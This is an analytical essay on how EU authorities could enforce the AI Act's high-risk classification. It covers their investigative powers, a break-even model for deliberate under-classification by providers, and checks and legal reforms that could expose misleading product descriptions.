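Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation applies to every AI system covered by the AI Act, whatever its category. The regulation lets authorities demand documents, inspect premises without notice and obtain product samples, under a cover identity if necessary. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, explain that its rules apply wherever the AI Act has no specific rule.

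The AI Act adds stronger powers, but only for high-risk systems. Their providers must give authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, including remotely where appropriate. An authority can obtain the source code on a reasoned request if two conditions are met:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
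- It has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

A provider that disputes the category could refuse to hand over its training data, arguing that its system is not high-risk. The authority's best reply is that its power to demand the data depends on the system's correct legal category, not on the provider's label, and that its general power to demand documents applies in any case. The condition on source code is harder to overcome because it refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, whereas the classification rules are in Section 1. Read literally, the Act does not let an authority demand the code to find out whether a system is high-risk.

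That limit probably matters little in a dispute about a system's purpose, because the code of a ranking program looks much the same whether it ranks brochures or job applicants. The training data are more revealing, since a provider would struggle to explain why it trained a purchasing tool on 200,000 CVs. The code would be more useful in a dispute about profiling, for example if a hidden score determined the order in which a "document parser" displayed its results.

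Which authority reads the file depends on how the system is used. The financial supervisor normally reads it for systems that banks and other regulated financial institutions supply or use in their financial services. For law enforcement, migration and justice, member states must choose their data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions. Two providers with equally vague purpose statements may therefore have their files read by authorities with very different expertise.

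Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain information created under the EU AI Act, which should include exemption assessments. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the provider if necessary. They can still ask a company directly where other laws give them that power.

### What the AI Office can do

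The AI Office is responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems that other companies in the same group build on that model. If a model developer sells its own hiring agent, the agent falls under the AI Office, but a start-up that sells a similar agent built on a licensed model answers to a national authority. Exceptions to the AI Office's responsibility include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

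In new Articles 75a to 75d, the European Union set out the Office's powers over the systems it supervises. Officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records on any medium, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations on the spot. Questioning staff could be especially useful in classification disputes, which are often about why a company described its product as it did. The Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system, explain it, and retain data and documents. A retention order could preserve the support messages in which staff explained how to rank candidates. The Office can appoint independent experts and auditors for technical questions.

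The Office can ask for information through a simple request or a formal decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If a company does not comply with a formal decision, the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day until it does. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day.

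The Office's power to fine seems broader in one respect than that of national authorities under Article 80, because it can fine infringements of any applicable provision, including those that the Act's general list of fines leaves out. On its face, this covers a provider that never wrote an exemption assessment, whatever the provider's motive. The Office can also recover the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules, and it must publish its decisions with the company's name.

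A company under investigation can offer commitments instead. It might promise to make its assistant refuse to rank job applicants, and the Office could make that promise binding and close the case. The assistant would then have to refuse a use that the documentation had only excluded in writing. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks its promise or has supplied misleading information.

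National authorities that suspect a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and it has up to four months to say whether it will. They can also ask the Office for help when they are investigating a high-risk system built on someone else's model and cannot get the information they need about that model. According to Article 75 as published on Springlex, the Office must within 30 days supply the information it considers relevant.

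### How many authorities exist

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the notified bodies. Another 12 had done so only in part or had proposals pending, and six had named neither. Germany has since moved from the second group to the first. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that the German telecoms regulator took over market surveillance and complaints on 29 July. That would bring the first group to ten if nothing else had changed.

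Even this count is uncertain. The institute includes Denmark because of a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. Official lists give a lower figure because they cover only the contact point that each country must designate. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also shows eight, three of them awaiting final adoption.

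These figures show who is responsible but not how many people do the work. In Germany, the TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* welcomed the new law but called for capable supervisory authorities to be built up quickly. The association represents testing companies, which have a commercial interest in thorough checks.

More is known about staffing at EU level. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times figure of about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit in the autumn. These staff deal mainly with general-purpose models, so few are likely to work on purpose statements for recruitment software. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks want the enforcement team to grow to 160 by 2030. The Czech outlet expects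 that, until then, authorities will act on complaints rather than check companies systematically.

The Commission also expects complaints to be essential to enforcement. Complaints may work for a chatbot that insults its users, but they work less well for a hidden ranking. New York City, for example, received few complaints about hiring tools.

### A break-even calculation

A provider that puts a high-risk system in a lower category saves the cost of compliance. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 per system, or adds up to 17% to development costs.

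Against this saving stands the risk of a fine. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces the rules, which set three maximum levels:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to authorities on request | €7.5 million or 1% |

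The limit is the higher of the two amounts for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises. In July 2026, the European Union extended this advantage, for the second and third levels, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise.

Let *C* be the compliance cost a provider avoids, *F* the fine, *L* any other losses if an authority catches it, and *p* the probability of that happening. A provider that classifies its system correctly pays *C*. One that under-classifies pays nothing if it escapes detection. If it is caught, it pays the fine and the other losses, and it still has to bring the system into compliance. Its expected cost is therefore *p* × (*C* + *F* + *L*), and under-classification is cheaper when:

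*p* < *C* ÷ (*C* + *F* + *L*)

Take a large company that avoids €400,000 in costs, faces a fine of €15 million and has no other losses:

400,000 ÷ (400,000 + 15,000,000) ≈ 2.6%

It gains only if its chance of being caught is below about one in 38. For a small company with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €150,000:

400,000 ÷ (400,000 + 150,000) ≈ 73%

The small company gains on average even if an authority would catch it two times out of three.

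The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of compliance. If compliance adds 17% to development costs, it would cost €400,000 only for a system that cost about €2.4 million to develop, almost half of the small company's annual turnover. For a system that cost €200,000 to develop, compliance would cost only €34,000. The table gives the break-even probability for several costs and adds a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million.

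| Compliance cost avoided | Large company (fine of €15 million) | Small mid-cap (€3 million) | Small company (€150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400,000 | 2.6% | 12% | 73% |
| €100,000 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 40% |
| €34,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 18% |

Before the July amendments, the mid-cap would have had the same thresholds as the large company. The thresholds are even lower for companies with a turnover above €500 million, because 3% of their turnover exceeds €15 million.

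The probability in the formula covers the whole time a product is on the market. If authorities examined 2% of under-classified systems each year, chosen at random, and always reached the right result, they would catch about 9.6% within five years. In the table, that is enough to deter the large company at every cost level and the mid-cap at the two lower ones, but not the small company at any level.

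These thresholds hold only if the authority imposes the maximum fine, which it need not do, and can prove circumvention where Article 80 requires this. If it could prove circumvention in only one of five cases it detected, the large company's expected fine would fall to €3 million and its threshold at the highest cost would rise to 12%. Under-classification would then pay for the large company too in the five-year example. If the authority could never prove circumvention and the provider always corrected its system on time, the fine would be zero, and under-classification would pay at any chance of detection below 100% unless the company had other losses.

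### Losses, customers and honest doubt

Other losses could change the small company's calculation much more than the large one's. If being caught also costs the small company a contract worth €1 million in profit, its threshold falls from 73% to 26%. The same loss hardly matters to the large company next to a €15 million fine. Damage to the large company's reputation could cost far more, particularly if the AI Office publishes the decision.

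Customers may also reject a product with a low risk classification before any authority challenges it. A bank or a hospital might insist on the full high-risk documentation, and a provider that avoided the paperwork would then lose the sale. But some customers will prefer the exempted product because it also frees them from the duties of a deployer. Nobody can yet observe which preference is stronger.

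Liability could add to the losses if a rejected applicant used an authority's findings in a discrimination claim. The applicant would first have to learn that the tool had played a part. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add liability provisions to the Act to close gaps.

Higher fines alone could not easily deter small companies. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine and other losses would have to reach nine times the avoided cost. At the upper cost estimate, that is €3.6 million, or 72% of the small company's annual turnover, a loss that could close the company. The alternatives are to detect more cases or to make compliance cheaper. The European Union has made compliance somewhat cheaper by letting smaller companies use simplified technical documentation and by extending simplified quality management to more of them. If this lowers their costs substantially,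 they also have less reason to under-classify.

A provider that under-classifies its system and is caught after three years has still postponed its compliance costs for three years, which is worth something to a start-up short of cash. A provider whose system is exempt because it was already on the market has no compliance costs to avoid until it significantly changes the design.

The calculation also assumes that every provider knows the correct category. Many will not, given that appliedAI could not clearly classify 40% of the systems it examined. A provider that believes its tool is exempt isn't weighing the chance of detection, so higher fines would do little to correct its mistake.

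Doubt can instead lead a cautious company to treat its system as high-risk. Suppose a large company thinks there is a 50% chance that its system is high-risk and a 10% chance that an authority will examine it. The chance of reclassification is then 5%. If reclassification always led to the full fine, the expected cost would be €770,000, so the company would do better to spend €400,000 on compliance, even though the law may not require it. Some companies will choose caution for less calculated reasons, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they applied stricter safeguards to models whose risk level they could not determine.

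When a provider over-classifies a system, it documents something that may pose little risk, and its customers may pay more. This is the best argument for treating honest mistakes leniently, as Article 80 does. Fining every wrong classification would deter more providers from deliberately under-classifying, but it would also give careful companies a reason to treat harmless software as high-risk.

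## Checks that would expose a misleading description

An authority needs evidence beyond the provider's description of its product to catch deliberate under-classification without punishing providers who are honestly unsure. It could compare documents, test the product, study how customers use it, look for suspicious numbers, review randomly chosen exemptions or listen to insiders. No authority has yet used any of these checks on a high-risk classification. The evidence for them comes from other fields, experiments with invented files and arithmetic.

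### Comparing the documents with each other

An inspector first collects what the provider has written about the product: the manual, the register entry, the exemption assessment, the website and, on request, customer contracts and bids for public tenders. The inspector then compares how they describe the system's task, its users, the people it affects and its output, and lists the passages that contradict each other.

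Tenders are especially useful because the buyer asks the questions. A city that wants to shortlist job applicants will ask bidders whether their software can rank applicants. A provider that registered its tool as software that "organises applications" then has to answer yes or risk losing the contract.

Comparing a provider's documents works best as a check when the provider excludes a use in its terms and promotes it elsewhere. In the American study of medical device marketing, a similar comparison found mismatches for 15 of the 67 devices for which anyone had mentioned or hinted at AI. The check probably takes a few hours per product. A provider can defeat it by keeping every document equally vague, or by making the promise only in a sales call. Archived web pages help if the provider used to be more candid.

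Language models could do this reading for thousands of products. Researchers have tested the models on related tasks, though not on finding contradictions between a provider's documents.

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had one model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems at four risk levels. A second model, which could look up articles of the AI Act, then classified them. It identified 88% of the high-risk systems, missing about ten of 86, and 82% of the systems it labelled high-risk were high-risk. It identified only 29% of the minimal-risk systems and often placed them one level too high. The researchers note that the choice of keywords can change which of the two lowest levels a system is assigned.

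The classifier accepted each system's stated use as true, which makes it a poor detector of misleading descriptions. If the documentation said that a system "organises applications", the classifier would assign a risk class on that basis. An authority might do better to have a model classify the manual and the sales page separately, then investigate the products for which the two answers differ.

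*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with legal experts on 120 invented excerpts of technical documentation. Three experts and ten models rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.863 on a measure of agreement with the experts' median rating, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Another model, o3 mini, was more favourable than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and stricter on only 2%, so an authority using it would miss many problems. Telling a third model to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate overall.

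The experts agreed with each other only moderately. For one credit-scoring excerpt, two gave the highest rating and one the lowest. All the invented systems were high-risk by design, so the study measured judgements about compliance, not classification. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

In the most recent test, by Virgolin and colleagues, the best assistants met every marking criterion on about 90% of the questions, and the weakest on about 62%. The question they failed most often was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The marking criteria required a clear "no" and counted "not necessarily" as wrong, and answers failed in 45 of 48 judgements. But "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, because such a system is high-risk if it profiles people. The researchers acknowledge that this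 criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

A provider could run the same software before publication and reword its manual until the model returns the lower category. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation in this way. An authority could make this harder by using several models and keeping its instructions to them secret, but it would still need a person to read the passages the software flags.

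### Testing the product on excluded uses

A tester can try the uses that the documents exclude. For the school assistant, the tester opens an ordinary customer account, uploads invented essays and asks for grades in several ways, from "mark these" to "sort these from strongest to weakest". The tester then records how many requests the assistant completed, such as 27 out of 30.

With a rate that high, the assistant does not enforce the exclusion in practice. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, this alone would not make it high-risk, because an exclusion does not have to include a technical block. But if the manual states that the assistant refuses to grade pupils' work, the test proves that statement false. Testing also exposes descriptions that understate a function, such as "organises" for a program that ranks.

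The tester could look for signs of the provider's intent by giving the same task to the general-purpose model the product is built on. If a purchasing tool ranks job applicants no better than the model alone, the model probably already had that ability. If the tool does much better, or fills in a field called "notice period", someone probably built it with recruiters in mind. Training records would be stronger evidence, since careful general-purpose design can also improve results.

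Testing online software may take little more than a subscription and an afternoon's work. Testing industrial and medical systems can require special equipment. Testing compliance with the ban on generating child sexual abuse material faces a legal obstacle, because producing the material is normally a crime, even for a tester. The European Union's amending regulation allows for red-teaming and evaluation where national law provides a defence.

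The provider could block only the most obvious wording or give suspected testers a stricter version, much as Volkswagen's software made its cars run cleaner during the official test. Authorities can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts, varying their requests and repeating the test after updates.

### Finding out how customers use it

Usage data are the best evidence against a provider that excludes a use in writing and ignores it in practice. Suppose an authority asks the maker of the purchasing tool to draw 1,000 random uploads from the past month and count the CVs. If there are 400, about 40% of that month's uploads are CVs, give or take three percentage points. That may not change the legal category, but the provider can no longer plausibly claim that it doesn't know about the recruiters.

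The uploads contain personal data about applicants who may never have heard of the provider, and customers may have been promised confidentiality. The authority could reduce the intrusion by letting the provider do the counting and hand over only the totals, while an independent expert rechecks a small sample on the provider's premises. Customer lists can be trade secrets, but that is mainly a reason not to publish them, because the Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they obtain.

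This makes usage evidence one of the more demanding checks, and it works only if the data exist. The AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, so a provider that under-classifies its system also avoids the duty to keep records that could expose the mistake. Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar incentive in risk assessment, where a provider that assigns zero probability to harms it has never recorded benefits from collecting less data.

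The same gap affects monitoring after sale, because only high-risk systems must have a monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for these plans by 2 September 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that much of the Act's reporting happens before a product reaches the market. A report can therefore be accurate when the provider files it and still miss the product's main effects.

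Authorities can also ask customers. A staffing agency may have written in its own data protection impact assessment that the tool scores applicants, because the GDPR applies whatever risk category the provider chose. Its recruiters can explain how they use the results. Customers are the best source when a provider has split a system into modules, since they see how the parts work together. But a customer has a reason to say little if changing the system's purpose might make it the provider.

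### Looking for clusters below a threshold

Where a category depends on a number, providers that adjust their figures tend to land just on the favourable side of the limit, as Gujarat's auditors did with their false dust readings. An analyst can look for this pattern in the reported figures of many providers. The analyst sets aside the figures close to the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and uses the curve to predict how many reports should fall just below the threshold. The excess mass is the difference between the actual and predicted numbers, as a share of the prediction:

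excess mass = (*O* − *C*) ÷ *C*

Here *O* is the observed number of reports just below the threshold and *C* is the number the curve predicts.

Suppose the curve predicts four AI models with training compute between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. If developers report seven, the excess mass is (7 − 4) ÷ 4 = 75%. But if models fall into that range independently, chance alone would produce seven or more about 11% of the time. If the curve predicts 40 and developers report 70, the excess mass is again 75%, but chance would produce a count that high less than once in 10,000 times.

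For the AI Act, the number of available figures is likely to stay small. Epoch AI had identified only 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold, and developers below it do not have to notify the Commission. The AI Office would have to request their technical documentation to get the figures. Canada's questionnaire would suit clustering analysis better, because it produces a percentage with fixed cut-offs. Purpose statements contain no such number, so the method cannot help with most Annex III systems.

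The calculation takes little work once an authority has the data. But even a clear cluster just below the threshold doesn't prove that anyone misreported. A developer may have stopped training early to stay under it, which does limit the model. Only the company's computing logs could distinguish that from a false figure. Developers can also defeat the method by aiming further below the threshold, where their reports no longer stand out.

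### Reviewing exemptions at random

Every check so far needs either a reason to pick a particular product or a set of numbers to analyse. An authority can also review systems at random, which would include exemptions that nobody has complained about. It draws systems from the EU database, requests their exemption assessments, compares these with the sales material and tests the products briefly. The authority doesn't need to suspect anything to request an assessment, but a formal evaluation under Article 80 requires "sufficient reason", which would have to come from this initial review.

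Let *q* be the share of exemptions that are false and *n* the number of reviews. If reviewers recognise every false exemption they see, the probability that a single review finds none is 1 − *q*. The probability that all *n* reviews find none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 10% of exemptions are false, 29 reviews give 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%. The number of reviews rises quickly when false exemptions are rare:

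| Share of exemptions that are false | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures hold for any register much larger than the sample, but they assume that reviewers recognise every false exemption. If reviewers recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one in 29 reviews falls to about 77%, and the authority needs 59 reviews to bring it back to 95%.

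Finding one false exemption is much easier than measuring how common they are. If reviewers check 29 files and find three false exemptions, the best estimate is about 10%, but the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. If they find none, the true share could still be close to 10%. Because honest reviewers may disagree, the authority should have two people review each file separately and report how often they disagree.

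Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a full compliance assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500 per system. At that rate, 29 reviews would take up to about 73 working days and cost €217,500, though checking only the classification should be cheaper.

A sample of this size can reveal a problem, but it won't deter anyone. If the register contained 2,000 exempted systems, 29 reviews a year would give each one about a 1.5% chance of selection, far below the break-even probability for a small company facing the highest compliance costs. The authority could sample more heavily from uses where a mistake would do more harm, such as recruitment and credit, and adjust for this when it estimates the overall share.

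The sample excludes systems that providers classify as outside Annex III. To find them, an authority would need a second list, compiled for example from public procurement records and exhibitor lists for recruitment trade fairs.

### Reports from staff and complainants

A product manager who reports a misleading description may know that the company removed the word "ranking" from the manual a week before launch, and why. Their account is often the only evidence of motive, on which a fine for circumvention under Article 80 depends. The authority checks the account, ideally supported by emails or development records, against the company's files. Such reports are particularly useful for exposing false statements about how a company developed or tested a product, which are hard to detect from outside.

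The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and has a secure inbox that lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. It is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. An employee of a start-up that builds recruitment software on someone else's model would normally have to report to a national authority.

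According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who use the tool should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Before 2 August 2026, they had to rely mainly on confidentiality, although the law already protected some reports about matters such as product safety and privacy. Since that date, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

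The Directive's definition of a breach includes acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules, as well as unlawful ones. It may therefore protect an employee who reports avoision even if a court later finds that the company kept to the letter of the Act. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, which could matter before the high-risk rules apply.

People outside the company can report too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a separate tool that any person or business can use to complain about AI systems the Office supervises. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains that there is also a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. They can complain, for example, if the model's provider has failed to supply the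 required technical documentation. Such a company is well placed to notice that the documentation omits a serious limitation, because the limitation will affect its own product.

A rejected job applicant is in a much weaker position, because they can complain only if they know the software played a part. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act also gives individuals no right to sue, although they may be able to sue under other EU laws.

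Receiving reports takes few resources, but the authority has to separate serious ones from mistakes and grudges. The person reporting may risk more, since legal protection against dismissal cannot guarantee them future work in a small industry. A company can also make reports less likely by giving sensitive instructions only orally, or by dividing the work so that nobody who writes the manual knows who buys the product.

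### Publishing the reasons for an exemption

Lawmakers could also change the rules so that providers gain less from a misleading description. The mildest reform would be to restore the summary of grounds that the July 2026 amendments removed from the register. Journalists, competitors and researchers, not only the authorities, could then compare a provider's reasons for its classification with its advertising.

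Providers who object that their reasons reveal trade secrets can still explain why their tools do not evaluate people, because the explanation does not require publishing code or customer names. The authority could keep a confidential version with the details. Some companies would copy wording that had worked for others, but identical explanations for different products are easy to search for and would give authorities a reason to look closer.

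The burden on small firms would be light because they must write the full assessment anyway. This reform seems the easiest of the four to justify, although it would not affect systems that providers classify as outside Annex III.

When a classification depends on a risk estimate, Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. A provider might truthfully state that a single use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. If customers use the system 50,000 times a year and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful use is more than 99%. Requiring both figures would prevent the provider from reporting only the lower one. The Commission's draft does not require a separate risk estimate for the Article 6(3) exemption, so this check would matter mainly if the final guidelines did.

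### Requiring an outside assessment

An outside assessor could examine every claimed exemption before the product goes on sale, which would catch exaggerated claims such as "preparatory task" earlier than any inspection. A full assessment would cost an estimated €7,500, a small sum compared with the savings of up to €400,000 that a provider might make by avoiding the high-risk duties. But the fee could be more than a small company earns from a harmless tool that sends applicants a confirmation email.

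There may also be too few qualified assessors. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for technical specialists, which range from $52,000 to $109,000 for senior roles at the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models. These figures are for experts on advanced models. Checking recruitment software requires less specialised skills, but organisations that provide outside assessments would still compete for some of the same people.

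The European Union has tried to ease the shortage for AI in regulated products. Notified bodies that already work under some product laws may assess such AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, before the high-risk duties for these products begin in August 2028. The bodies can apply for full designation during or after that period, in some cases with a single application for both laws.

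Lawmakers could reduce the cost and the shortage by requiring outside assessment only for exemptions in recruitment, credit and a few other areas, or only for a random sample. The authority would have to choose the assessor, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that providers could not pick a lenient one. Even then, an assessor could not settle every case, since the legal experts who rated the invented files disagreed despite their training in the Act.

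### Presuming that a system is high-risk

The Act treats Annex III systems as high-risk unless an exemption applies, but the provider decides whether one does. A stronger presumption would keep the high-risk duties in force until an authority accepted the provider's reasons for claiming an exemption, as already happens with the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

A stronger presumption would remove the advantage providers gain by resolving every doubt in their own favour. It would also be expensive. If doubtful cases are as common as in appliedAI's sample, many providers would have to document harmless products, and small firms could run out of money while waiting for an answer.

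A deadline would help, for example if the exemption took effect after 60 days unless the authority objected. An understaffed authority might let most applications through unread, but the provider would at least have put its reasons on record before the sale. Authorities could also publish standard exemptions for common harmless tasks, so that a company selling an interview scheduler would not need an individual decision.

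### Testing capability instead of purpose

Most general assistants would become high-risk if the capability-based test in the ban on intimate-image generators applied to all of Annex III. A narrower rule could require providers to take reasonable steps against the uses they exclude. A provider that wrote "not for recruitment" would then have to block obvious requests to rank applicants, or at least respond to evidence that its customers were making such requests.

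This would turn many exclusions that exist only on paper into real limits, but it would be difficult for small developers that sell downloadable software and cannot see what customers do with it. The European Union's regulation on intimate images already makes a similar distinction. Providers that keep control of their system through a platform or web interface can be expected to take measures such as tracking and reporting misuse. A rule on excluded uses could follow the same approach.

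Monitoring customers would raise privacy concerns. A provider could meet a limited duty by automatically recognising typical CV-ranking requests, without staff reading them, but it would block some harmless requests by mistake.

Lawmakers could also tie duties to the developer instead of the product. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss California's and New York's laws on advanced AI as examples of this approach. A company's revenue is harder to disguise with a purpose statement, but a rule limited to large developers would miss a small company that sells a hiring tool to thousands of employers.

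### Matching the checks to the wording

The matches below are predictions, and an authority would often need a second check to confirm what the first one suggests.

| Drafting move | Check most likely to reveal it | What could remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Naming one narrow use while selling the product for a listed one | Comparing the manual with sales pages and tenders | Promises made only in sales calls |
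| Describing a product as suitable for everything | Comparing its documents for limits and testing it on Annex III uses | Whether a foreseeable use is also an intended one |
| Excluding a use that many customers rely on | Usage data and interviews with customers | Whether actual use affects the legal category |
| Calling a ranking or scoring tool an "organiser" | Testing the product with invented applications | Why the provider chose the word |
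| Splitting a system into modules that seem harmless | Examining how customers combine them | Whether the provider intended the combination |
| Exaggerating how minor an exempted task is | Random review by two people | Honest disagreement about the task |
| Placing a system outside Annex III without registering it | Random review of products found on the market | How many products the list misses |
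| Calling software learned from data "rule-based" | Staff reports and development records | How much people changed the learned rules |
| Calling a safety-relevant component an "efficiency aid" | Testing what happens when it fails | Whether the failure is realistic |
| Renaming an emotion score "engagement" | Staff reports and the labels in the training data | Whether the score measures tiredness or mood |
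| Reporting compute just below the threshold | Checking the figure against computing logs, with clustering as a first sign | Whether the logs are complete |
| Submitting test results from a weaker version | Repeating the tests on the version customers receive | Differences in tools and settings |
| Denying that the product was built for a listed use | Staff reports, backed by emails and training records | Instructions given only orally |
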